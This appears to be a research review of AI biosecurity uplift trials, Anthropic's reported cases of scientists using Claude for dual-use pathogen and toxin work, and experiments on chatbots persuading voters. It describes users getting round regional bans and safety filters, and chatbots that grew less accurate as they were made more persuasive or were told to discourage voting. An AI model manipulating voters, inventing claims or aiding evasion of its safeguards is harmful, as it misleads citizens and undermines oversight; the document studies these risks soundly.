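The trial's result differed from what forecasters had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Before the results came out, their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. That predicted gain of 15 points is well outside the trial's interval.

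The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, but they also expected AI to help more than it did. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the differences between these groups could be due to chance. Still, the people who knew the laboratory work best were surprisingly optimistic about beginners, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn.

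Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After hearing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

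The forecasters clearly regard the trial as relevant to real danger but not decisive. We also have no good way to check probabilities this small. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, we will still have almost no evidence about whether 0.2% or 0.7% was the better estimate.

### The computer-based trial

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied novices who worked only on computers. The 57 participants attempted questions and tasks from eight benchmarks, including the VCT. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, switching between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had a technical background and could program, typically did one long task each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI.

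Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in accuracy. Accuracy was just over 17% with AI and about 5% without it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The novices with AI were still wrong more than four times out of five, partly because many questions required them to identify every correct statement.

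On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The comparison shows that novices with AI and plenty of time can beat hurried experts without AI, which is still a considerable improvement on what novices could do without AI.

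The models often did better on their own than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, novices using AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. Some participants evidently rejected good advice or chose badly between conflicting answers. Most of those with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them.

The odds ratio doesn't reflect this trial's weaknesses. The VCT scores and most of the other question-and-answer results come from the same ten people, who alternated between the two conditions in a fixed, non-random order. Some participants had tested AI models before, so they may have used them better than ordinary beginners would. The effect is probably too large for these problems to fully explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

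### Why both results can be right

The models explain little of the difference in results, because participants in both trials had access to o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI raised the odds of success at growing cells, the laboratory task with the clearest benefit, by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 4.16 for the computer-based tasks.

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill. A beginner can read that a sample must be kept sterile, but still has to keep it sterile and recognise when the cells look unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. A video can show a movement that is hard to describe. AI can also mislead beginners about the equipment in front of them. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. While preparing it, the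 researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound, and it kept telling people to press a red button on a device that had none. Such errors became less common after the researchers switched models.

The pilot involved ten employees with no laboratory experience, who attempted three days of basic work with bacteria. Three of the five who had access to OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who didn't. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time, so the pilot is more useful for its observations than for its success rates.

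*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later study of the Active Site transcripts by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that hands-on skill is only part of the explanation. It examined the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group had the lower success rate. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones and, according to their notebooks, used them. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked.

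Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole AI group. The higher figure probably overstates how easy the hands-on part was, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But bad advice from the models clearly held some participants back, and better models could remove that obstacle even if nobody's manual skills improved.

How people word their questions also matters. In the computer-based trial, participants worked from precisely worded questions written by experts, which they could give to a model. In the laboratory, a participant whose cells were dying had to notice the problem, describe it and decide what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on poorly written questions than 2026 models do. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Yet participants who used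 AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not detectably more successful at growing cells, so encouraging people to use it more might not have helped.

The two trials also count success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer separately, so one good piece of advice could earn a point. In the laboratory trial, one bad step could ruin weeks of work, and a person had to succeed at all three core tasks to count towards the main result. Participants could attempt virus production only after growing cells successfully, which left two difficult tasks to get through. If success at those two had been unrelated, only about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual rates were higher, which suggests that a few able people did well at everything. Consistent with this, scores on a reasoning test predicted success at growing cells.

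One result within the computer-based trial points the same way. On a long virology design task, novices with AI scored 53% and novices without it 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the paper that the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage because the internet group didn't have to search for it. The result is only suggestive, since they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two trials, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

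### Outdated models and harmless tasks

The models in both trials are well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That is reasonable, but a model that avoids those mistakes when tested on a computer may still not help a novice succeed in a laboratory. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only 7% of people with AI to complete the core sequence in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated AI's help the first time and may have overcorrected.

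Newer benchmarks show that the models still have trouble with some parts of laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to decide what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The criteria reflect what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for choosing an equally sensible alternative.

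OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built them because other benchmarks use tidy figures selected for scientific papers, which may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers are trained people doing legitimate work, so their experience doesn't show how much a beginner would gain.

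A repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models would be much better evidence, but none appears to have been published. The closest is a planning exercise in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company. Reflection asked 20 novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used its new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The exercise was too small to produce a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It also had no group without AI, so it could test only whether Beam adds risk beyond that from Kimi K3. Reflection reports that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

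The delay is partly practical. According to METR's post, organising the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark, so METR's post describes skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks can be trusted.

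Another objection is that making a weapon would be harder than growing cells and producing a harmless virus. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the tasks, especially the work with DNA. The 5 to 7% who finished is therefore not an estimate of the share of novices who could make a dangerous virus. These differences could bias the estimate of uplift in either direction, because AI might help more with planning and purchasing, which the trial excluded, or its advice might fail more often on harder work.

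Researchers generally have to use harmless substitutes, but most of the forecasters thought that success at these tasks would correlate strongly with the ability to construct an influenza virus. That supports the choice of tasks, though many of the same forecasters had misjudged how well the novices would do.

### Novices or experts

Some critics think the trials studied the wrong people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Experts know what to ask a model, are more likely to notice a wrong answer, and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge. If AI helps experts before it helps novices, researchers who test only novices will detect the risk late.

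The main reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would want to kill on a large scale. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 such people, but its 200,000 or so biologists with doctorates would, on average, include only 0.2. An expert would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous. We have no good estimate of that ratio, and it could be very large for a task as difficult as making a biological weapon. The calculation also assumes that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want to kill on this scale.

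AI may expand what experts can achieve, as well as making their existing work easier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that experts can use AI agents to test and improve far more designs than before. A trial based on a known laboratory task would not measure this, even if the participants were experts.

There is some evidence about experts, but it comes from planning exercises. In a trial with 50 experts and 50 students that OpenAI published in 2024, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported a stronger result for biologists with PhD-level training who planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available score and those with only the internet 37%, although reviewers judged none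 of the plans fully viable. Anthropic had earlier run similar trials with novices, typically with only 8 to 10 people, and cited the improvement with AI in those trials as one of its reasons for stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

No published trial seems to have tested whether AI helps experts in the laboratory. According to METR's post, such a trial would be harder to run because experts are more difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work would need closer oversight because it might produce dangerous knowledge. Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do, so a small randomised trial could easily end up with unequal groups. One solution is to have each expert do two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, so that each person serves as their own control. Harmless tasks would still show whether AI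 makes experienced biologists faster or more reliable.

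## Anthropic's published cases of suspicious biological research

There is now some evidence of what experts ask AI to do outside trials. Anthropic's September 2026 report on the Russian espionage group also describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for dual-use research on dangerous viruses and toxins. According to Anthropic, the scientists got around its ban on use from certain regions, and several had state support.

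AI companies were already publishing threat-intelligence reports, and OpenAI had done so for two years by the time of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). But Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company in any industry had publicly shared evidence that its platform might have been misused to develop biological weapons. Earlier evidence of real-world misuse had come from academics, governments, international organisations and journalists.

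The claim to be first is narrow. A Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026, summarised in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, mostly poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, which the law did not require. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers such queries to the police when it considers the danger credible.

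The Journal's story relied on current and former employees of AI companies and on outside specialists, so Anthropic may still be the first company to publish such evidence itself. But the story suggests that companies had relevant records before any of them published a case. The earlier lack of published cases was therefore weak evidence that nobody was asking AI models for help with suspicious biological research.

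### The five cases

Anthropic could see what users typed, what they shared with Claude and some account details, but not what happened in their laboratories. It did not name the institutions or countries, partly because identifying the scientists could put them at risk.

The first investigation began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The project would study changes that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Chikungunya is spread by mosquitoes and can cause months of severe pain. Such research can help with vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced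 the request to an intermediary platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. Claude later helped to edit some of the project's research outputs, and Anthropic inferred from these that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic blocked all the researchers' original requests but not all their later ones, although an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams says that it blocked every attempt. The physician Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that it is also unclear whether another company's model gave the help that Claude had refused.

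Another investigation in May concerned a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about highly pathogenic bird flu. The researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the respiratory tract. About half of the people with confirmed infections have died, but the virus does not yet spread efficiently between people. Research on how that might change could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help somebody create a dangerous strain.

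Anthropic saw signs of a credible institution behind the bird flu work. It inferred from the labels on some of the data that the group probably had physical access to virus samples. It judged the plan to be at a very early stage, but also cites the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes building up the skills and materials to create a potential pandemic virus. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an early plan and an inference about samples.

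The third project concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. A customer of a reseller used Opus 5, a far more capable model than those in the bird flu case, to write a grant application for a state-associated laboratory. Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The stated aim was to understand how these viruses evade the immune system and to confirm a way of weakening them, so the safety filters let the request through. Gounder describes the project as an attempt to make the viruses better at evading immunity, which is close to the opposite. Anthropic argues that the same knowledge could serve either purpose. It does not say whether the application won funding or whether the laboratory did any of the work.

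The remaining two cases involved venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to catalogue animal venoms and design new molecules from them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the catalogued molecules act on the same targets as paralysing toxins under international export controls. The other researcher was redesigning toxins for a national research programme, and the stated purposes were again largely medical. This researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports. Anthropic doesn't know, or doesn't disclose, why.

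Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, so it did not need to establish misuse. Its filters had let most of the work through because they are meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said the main threat was that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The people in Anthropic's cases, however, already had training, and at least some had the facilities.

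### How much Claude helped

Anthropic estimates uplift only for the bird flu case. It considers the uplift limited and describes the help as mainly "clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design", but choosing what to study and how to study it is more than clerical work. A better reason to think the help was modest is that the researcher had access only to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were too weak to do biology at an expert's level.

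Claude may have saved more time in the orthopoxvirus case, since scientists often spend weeks on a grant application. But writing an application faster doesn't necessarily speed up the experiments, and a trained virologist could have written it without AI. Anthropic reports that Claude's help with dual-use projects ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself, but it doesn't measure the effect on any laboratory result.

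Anthropic concludes that state actors "of concern" are associated with significant dual-use research and routinely get around its controls to use Claude for it. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it does not consider the cases evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* goes much further and describes scientists using the models "to develop biological weapons".

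### The 30-day sweep

Five selected cases can't show how common such research is, but a search Anthropic ran helps a little. It covered 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

The sweep makes the five cases look less typical. A reader who saw only those cases might conclude that scientists at such institutions mainly use Claude for alarming projects. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* obscures this by describing all 35 or so efforts as potentially concerning.

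But Anthropic doesn't give the number of dual-use projects, as Gounder notes. If "most" means more than half of 35, the number could be anywhere from a few to 17. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it linked accounts to institutions, and it would have missed any scientists who hid their affiliation well.

The sweep also has no comparison group. Universities in the United States and Europe also do plenty of dual-use research. If Anthropic had classified 35 projects from institutions in permitted countries the same way, we could tell whether the share of dual-use work in its sample was unusual. We also can't identify a trend from one month's figure, but the company could repeat the search every few months with the same method and publish the counts.

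### Why intent is hard to read

Defensive and offensive research in biology can involve the same questions, and even the same experiments, until somebody decides how to use the results. A virologist who studies how a virus spreads may be doing what a health ministry wants. By contrast, a hacker who breaks into a company with stolen passwords has already done something wrong, whatever he plans to do with the data.

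Scientists may not know that their own research serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected in 1992, described colleagues who learned its real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. So a scientist's sincere statement of peaceful intent doesn't rule out a weapons programme.

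Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors make their requests look harmless, while people who openly state a wish to do harm are often less capable. This is plausible, but then an innocent-looking request could come from either a weapons programme or ordinary research. A clue is useful only if it is more likely to appear in a weapons programme. Suppose that 1 in 100 projects of this kind belonged to a weapons programme, and that scientists in such programmes were twice as likely as others to hide details of their work. Finding that a scientist had hidden details would then raise the probability of a weapons programme from 1% to only about 2%.

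By this reasoning, hiding one's location is very weak evidence of harmful intent, because anyone in a blocked region has to do it to use Claude. An expert who spoke anonymously to Gounder similarly said that the cases are compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European colleagues. The deliberate vagueness in the toxin case is stronger evidence because the regional ban doesn't explain it, but legitimate scientists may also be vague to keep unpublished ideas from rivals.

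Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. The pathogens are current threats to public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The US military also funds research on infectious diseases that endanger its troops. His point about pathogens applies better to the virus projects than to the work on toxins. To judge a case, he would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations and funding, and whether the country has an active weapons programme. Readers of the published cases don't have this information, though Anthropic may have some of it.

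Two specialists who saw the report before publication were more alarmed. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the former Pentagon official Andrew Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, considered them real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Both attribute an intent to the scientists that Anthropic says it could not establish.

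Weber's argument for keeping such researchers away from the models is better than his description of the researchers. He argues that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. If so, some scientists in those countries probably contribute to weapons programmes, and refusing advanced help to every scientist there could be sensible even if most are innocent. The innocent ones would, however, lose a useful tool for medical research. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, but that such work at a military institution was "concerning". Anthropic chose caution because missing a real weapons project could have severe consequences.

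### Whether outsiders can check the claims

Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who doubted the report, complaining that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". This is largely true of the biology cases, whereas Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the cyber cases. The closest equivalents in biology would be the names of laboratories or the text of the grant applications, and publishing those could expose scientists who may have done nothing wrong. Weber and Monarez read the report in advance, but that is different from examining the messages behind it.

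Combs also mentions the accusation that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are. Anthropic has an interest here, since it uses the cases to argue that companies should offer advanced biological help only to vetted users. But it admits that a banned operator returned within days and that its filters let most of the toxin work through, and it plays down Claude's contribution to the bird flu research. A company that only wanted to advertise its models or its safeguards would probably have left this out.

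Anthropic gave its findings on the chikungunya case to government authorities and to other AI companies whose models the platform had used. Those companies could check part of Anthropic's account by searching their own records and say publicly whether they had seen the same activity. As of early December 2026, none appears to have done so or to have published biological cases of its own.

No law required Anthropic to publish anything. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for catching and disclosing the activity but warned that such efforts are voluntary. Voluntary disclosure affects the evidence as well as safety, because the number of known cases depends partly on which companies look for them and are willing to report what they find.

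### Whether the cases count as incidents

On the published evidence, none of the five cases meets the definition of an incident used for the cyberattacks, which requires an attack or an attempted attack. The cases are real events involving AI, but nobody has shown that any of the scientists was attempting an attack or working for a weapons programme.

Other definitions are looser. The automated label in OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) classes the ChatGPT queries as an "AI Incident" on the ground that the chatbot's answers directly or indirectly caused harm, but the entry doesn't identify anyone who was hurt. In April, the same monitor had used a stricter test in OECD's *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), which classed the model as a "hazard" because it could plausibly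 lead to harm but had not yet done so. By that test, the ChatGPT queries and Anthropic's five cases would be hazards at most.

Some of the ChatGPT users asked openly for weapons or poisons, so they may be closer to an attempted attack than the scientists. They may also have been curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot's limits, and Pearl's summary doesn't separate these motives from real plans. To reclassify one of Anthropic's cases as an incident, investigators would need evidence from outside the chat records, such as proof that the military institute planned to use its chikungunya research in a weapon.

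## Randomised experiments on persuading voters

Persuasion is much easier to test than biological weapons. Researchers can have an AI system try to change participants' minds, measure whether it succeeds, and explain the experiment to them afterwards. Two large studies published in December 2025, one in Nature and one in Science, did this with political opinions. Both found that a short conversation with a chatbot changes what people say about candidates and policies.

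### Chatbots in three national campaigns

For their Nature study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans in the late summer of 2024, then 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 national elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 (strongly for one) to 100 (strongly for the other). They also named the policy issue that mattered most to them or, in part of the American sample, the personal quality they most wanted in a candidate.

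The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. In the standard version, the chatbot received the participant's earlier answers and instructions to be polite and rely on facts. After three rounds of messages, participants rated the candidates again.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports the best-known result. A conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This figure may be slightly too high because it compares the same people's answers before and after the conversation. Someone who starts at 100, the top of the scale, can only move down, so random variation in their answers can look like persuasion.

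The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem. It covers all participants, including those who already supported the chatbot's candidate and whose support could not rise much further.

| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups, in points | 95% interval | Gap when the chatbots had to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Not tested |
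| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | 2.2 |

The gaps of about 10 points in Canada and Poland are between groups that two chatbots had pushed in opposite directions. Each chatbot moved its own group by about 5 points on average. If only one campaign had used a chatbot, it would therefore have gained about 5 points, and if both had, much of the effect might have cancelled out.

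A shift on this scale doesn't always change a vote, since someone who moves from 100 to 96 will almost certainly vote the same way. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot that supported her, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with one that supported him. In Canada, the equivalent increases were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre.

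The largest effect came from a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views, those whose chatbot argued for "yes" ended up 22.7 points closer to "yes" than those whose chatbot argued for "no". People probably change their views more on questions they have heard less about. That could also explain the small American effect, since voters already knew a lot about Trump.

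Other explanations are possible. Canada and Poland have more than two competitive parties. The researchers also told the American chatbots to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, which may have muddled the chatbots' message, and they dropped this instruction in Canada. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

*AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that chatbots often did better than traditional methods such as television advertising. In the American case, the advantage was modest. In their replies to the referees, which Nature published under the manuscript's title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers concede that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional political advertisements.

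### What remained a month later

Of the Americans, 1,936 (84%) answered the questions again, on average 41 days later. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. They fitted the equation

(t₂ − t₀) = a + b(t₁ − t₀) + c·t₀,

where t₀ is a person's rating before the conversation, t₁ the rating just after it and t₂ the rating at follow-up. If b is 1, the whole immediate change lasted, and if b is 0, none of it did. The estimate was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.44. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original view.

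A simpler test compares the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up. By then the gap had shrunk to about 26% of its original size, or roughly three-quarters of a point on the 100-point scale, and was not statistically different from zero. The researchers reply that this test is weak when an effect has faded and some participants have left. In their simulations, it detected a lasting effect in 41% of scenarios, compared with 85% for the equation.

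That is a fair defence, but the equation compares people who changed their rating a lot with people who changed it a little, and the researchers didn't randomise how much people changed. A participant might have changed her rating because the survey made her think about the election, and then kept the new rating. The equation would count this as lasting persuasion even if the chatbot had contributed nothing.

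The researchers consider such problems very unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. That short gap rules out the influence of most outside events, but not the effect of taking the survey. A month later, a direct comparison of the groups found that the share intending to vote for Harris was 3.0 percentage points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, a statistically significant difference. The same comparison for Trump showed no difference. Some of the effect probably lasted, but the estimate that a third of it did is less certain than it sounds.

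### What made the chatbots persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the much larger Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), to find out which features of a model make it persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British participants talked with 19 AI models about 707 political issues.

Post-training, the extra training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text, made the most difference. Here it was used to make the model more persuasive, and it increased the effect by up to 51%. Instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. These figures are relative, so if an ordinary model moved people by 10 points, one with the best post-training would move them by about 15. Tailoring the arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less.

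The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. The Nature study supports this with a different method. Some chatbots in Canada and Poland were instructed to avoid facts, and they told stories and built rapport instead. As the table shows, this reduced their persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and more than three-quarters in Poland. Stopping the Polish chatbots from personalising their arguments did not significantly reduce their persuasiveness.

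In the British experiments, however, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The inaccuracy may be a side effect, since a model that has to produce many facts may use up the well-established ones and start inventing others, so the result doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* sums up the evidence by describing AI as equally persuasive whether it tells the truth or lies. Lin and colleagues likewise found no link between a conversation's accuracy and how persuasive it was, but they did not deliberately vary accuracy, so accuracy could still increase or reduce persuasion.

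The Nature study also found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims in all three countries, although the standard instructions told chatbots on both sides to rely on facts. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, which discusses both studies, the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

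The accuracy scores came from another AI model, and the researchers checked them against ratings from a politically balanced group of people. Some low scores seem to reflect one-sidedness as much as falsehood. One passage defending Trump's support for school vouchers got 20 out of 100, partly because it left out the criticisms of vouchers, as persuasive messages usually do. A pro-Harris passage got 44 for the more straightforward mistake of presenting proposals from her 2020 campaign as current policy.

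The Nature researchers published their numerical data but withheld the conversations and the software that produced them, because they were concerned that somebody could use the conversations to post-train a more persuasive model. This concern is reasonable, since post-training was the most powerful method tested in the British research. Persuasion research, like biology research, can therefore be dual-use.

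### Real elections, recruited participants

The campaigns were real, but these were survey experiments. The participants had signed up to answer surveys for money, read the chatbot's messages because that was the task, and reported their attitudes a few minutes later. In a field experiment, the results would have to include everyone who was offered the chatbot, even those who ignored it. Because ballots are secret, the researchers would also have to measure turnout, or use election results in randomly chosen districts.

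Participants' beliefs about the chatbot also matter. According to Nature Asia, they knew it would try to persuade them. According to the study's supplement, however, the researchers told them that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and that the purpose was to see how people and AI interact. An honest campaign could not say this about its own chatbot. If people are more open to a source they think is neutral, the experiments overstate what such a campaign could achieve, though they may be a better guide to covert persuasion.

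One referee raised the related problem of self-selection, since people who choose to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be easier for it to persuade. The researchers agreed and added the point to their paper. An exploratory analysis of their Canadian results gives the objection some support, because participants who trusted AI more were also persuaded more. But the effect was still present among those with little trust, so self-selection probably inflates the effect without fully explaining it.

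The same referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points would matter in a national election full of competing messages. The researchers replied by pointing to the question about voting intentions, and to changes of around 10 percentage points among Canadians and Poles who had initially preferred another candidate. This is a good answer to the doubt about size, but it doesn't address competing messages, because nobody in the experiments heard a reply from the other side.

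The referee also questioned the statistics, counting more than 40 analyses of outcomes. With that many, a few will look significant by chance. The researchers at first saw no need to correct for this because they had registered their few main outcomes in advance, but they later added a correction. The main results remained significant. A secondary comparison between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalising psychedelics did not, so the researchers removed a sentence that relied on it.

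Two referees, Vargiu and Nai, asked whether it was surprising that the chatbots were polite and factual when the researchers had told them to be. In response, the researchers included a group in Poland whose chatbot was given no advice on how to persuade. That chatbot behaved much like the others and had about the same effect, so a campaign could get most of the effect without expertise in writing instructions.

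The referee also noted that the study measured no real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. This was partly deliberate, as the researchers told participants about the experiment before election day so that it would not affect how they voted. More realistic experiments carry a greater risk of changing an election.

### The cost of 10,000 votes

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* that used two survey experiments to estimate the cost of persuading a voter. Chatbots were about as persuasive as conventional campaign advertising and cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

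At these prices, a campaign that wants 10,000 more votes would pay between $480,000 and $750,000 for chatbots, compared with $1 million for traditional methods. In a close race, that saving looks like a strong reason to switch to chatbots.

But the campaign first has to get people to talk to the chatbot. Suppose that a conversation wins over 2 people in 100, which is close to the American result in the Nature study. To gain 10,000 votes, the campaign needs 10,000 ÷ 0.02 = 500,000 completed conversations. If 1 in 100 of the people it contacts finishes a conversation, it has to contact 50 million. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day, it has to contact 150 million, about as many people as vote in a US presidential election.

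The 1% response rate is an assumption, and a well-designed chatbot might do better. Even so, the calculation shows why the price alone is misleading. The estimate of $48 to $75 includes the cost of reaching people, but a campaign can't buy unlimited votes at that price. Once it has talked to everyone who is willing, further conversations become more expensive or impossible to get. Television advertisements, by contrast, reach viewers who never asked to see them. The study therefore concluded that traditional methods currently scale better, despite their higher price.

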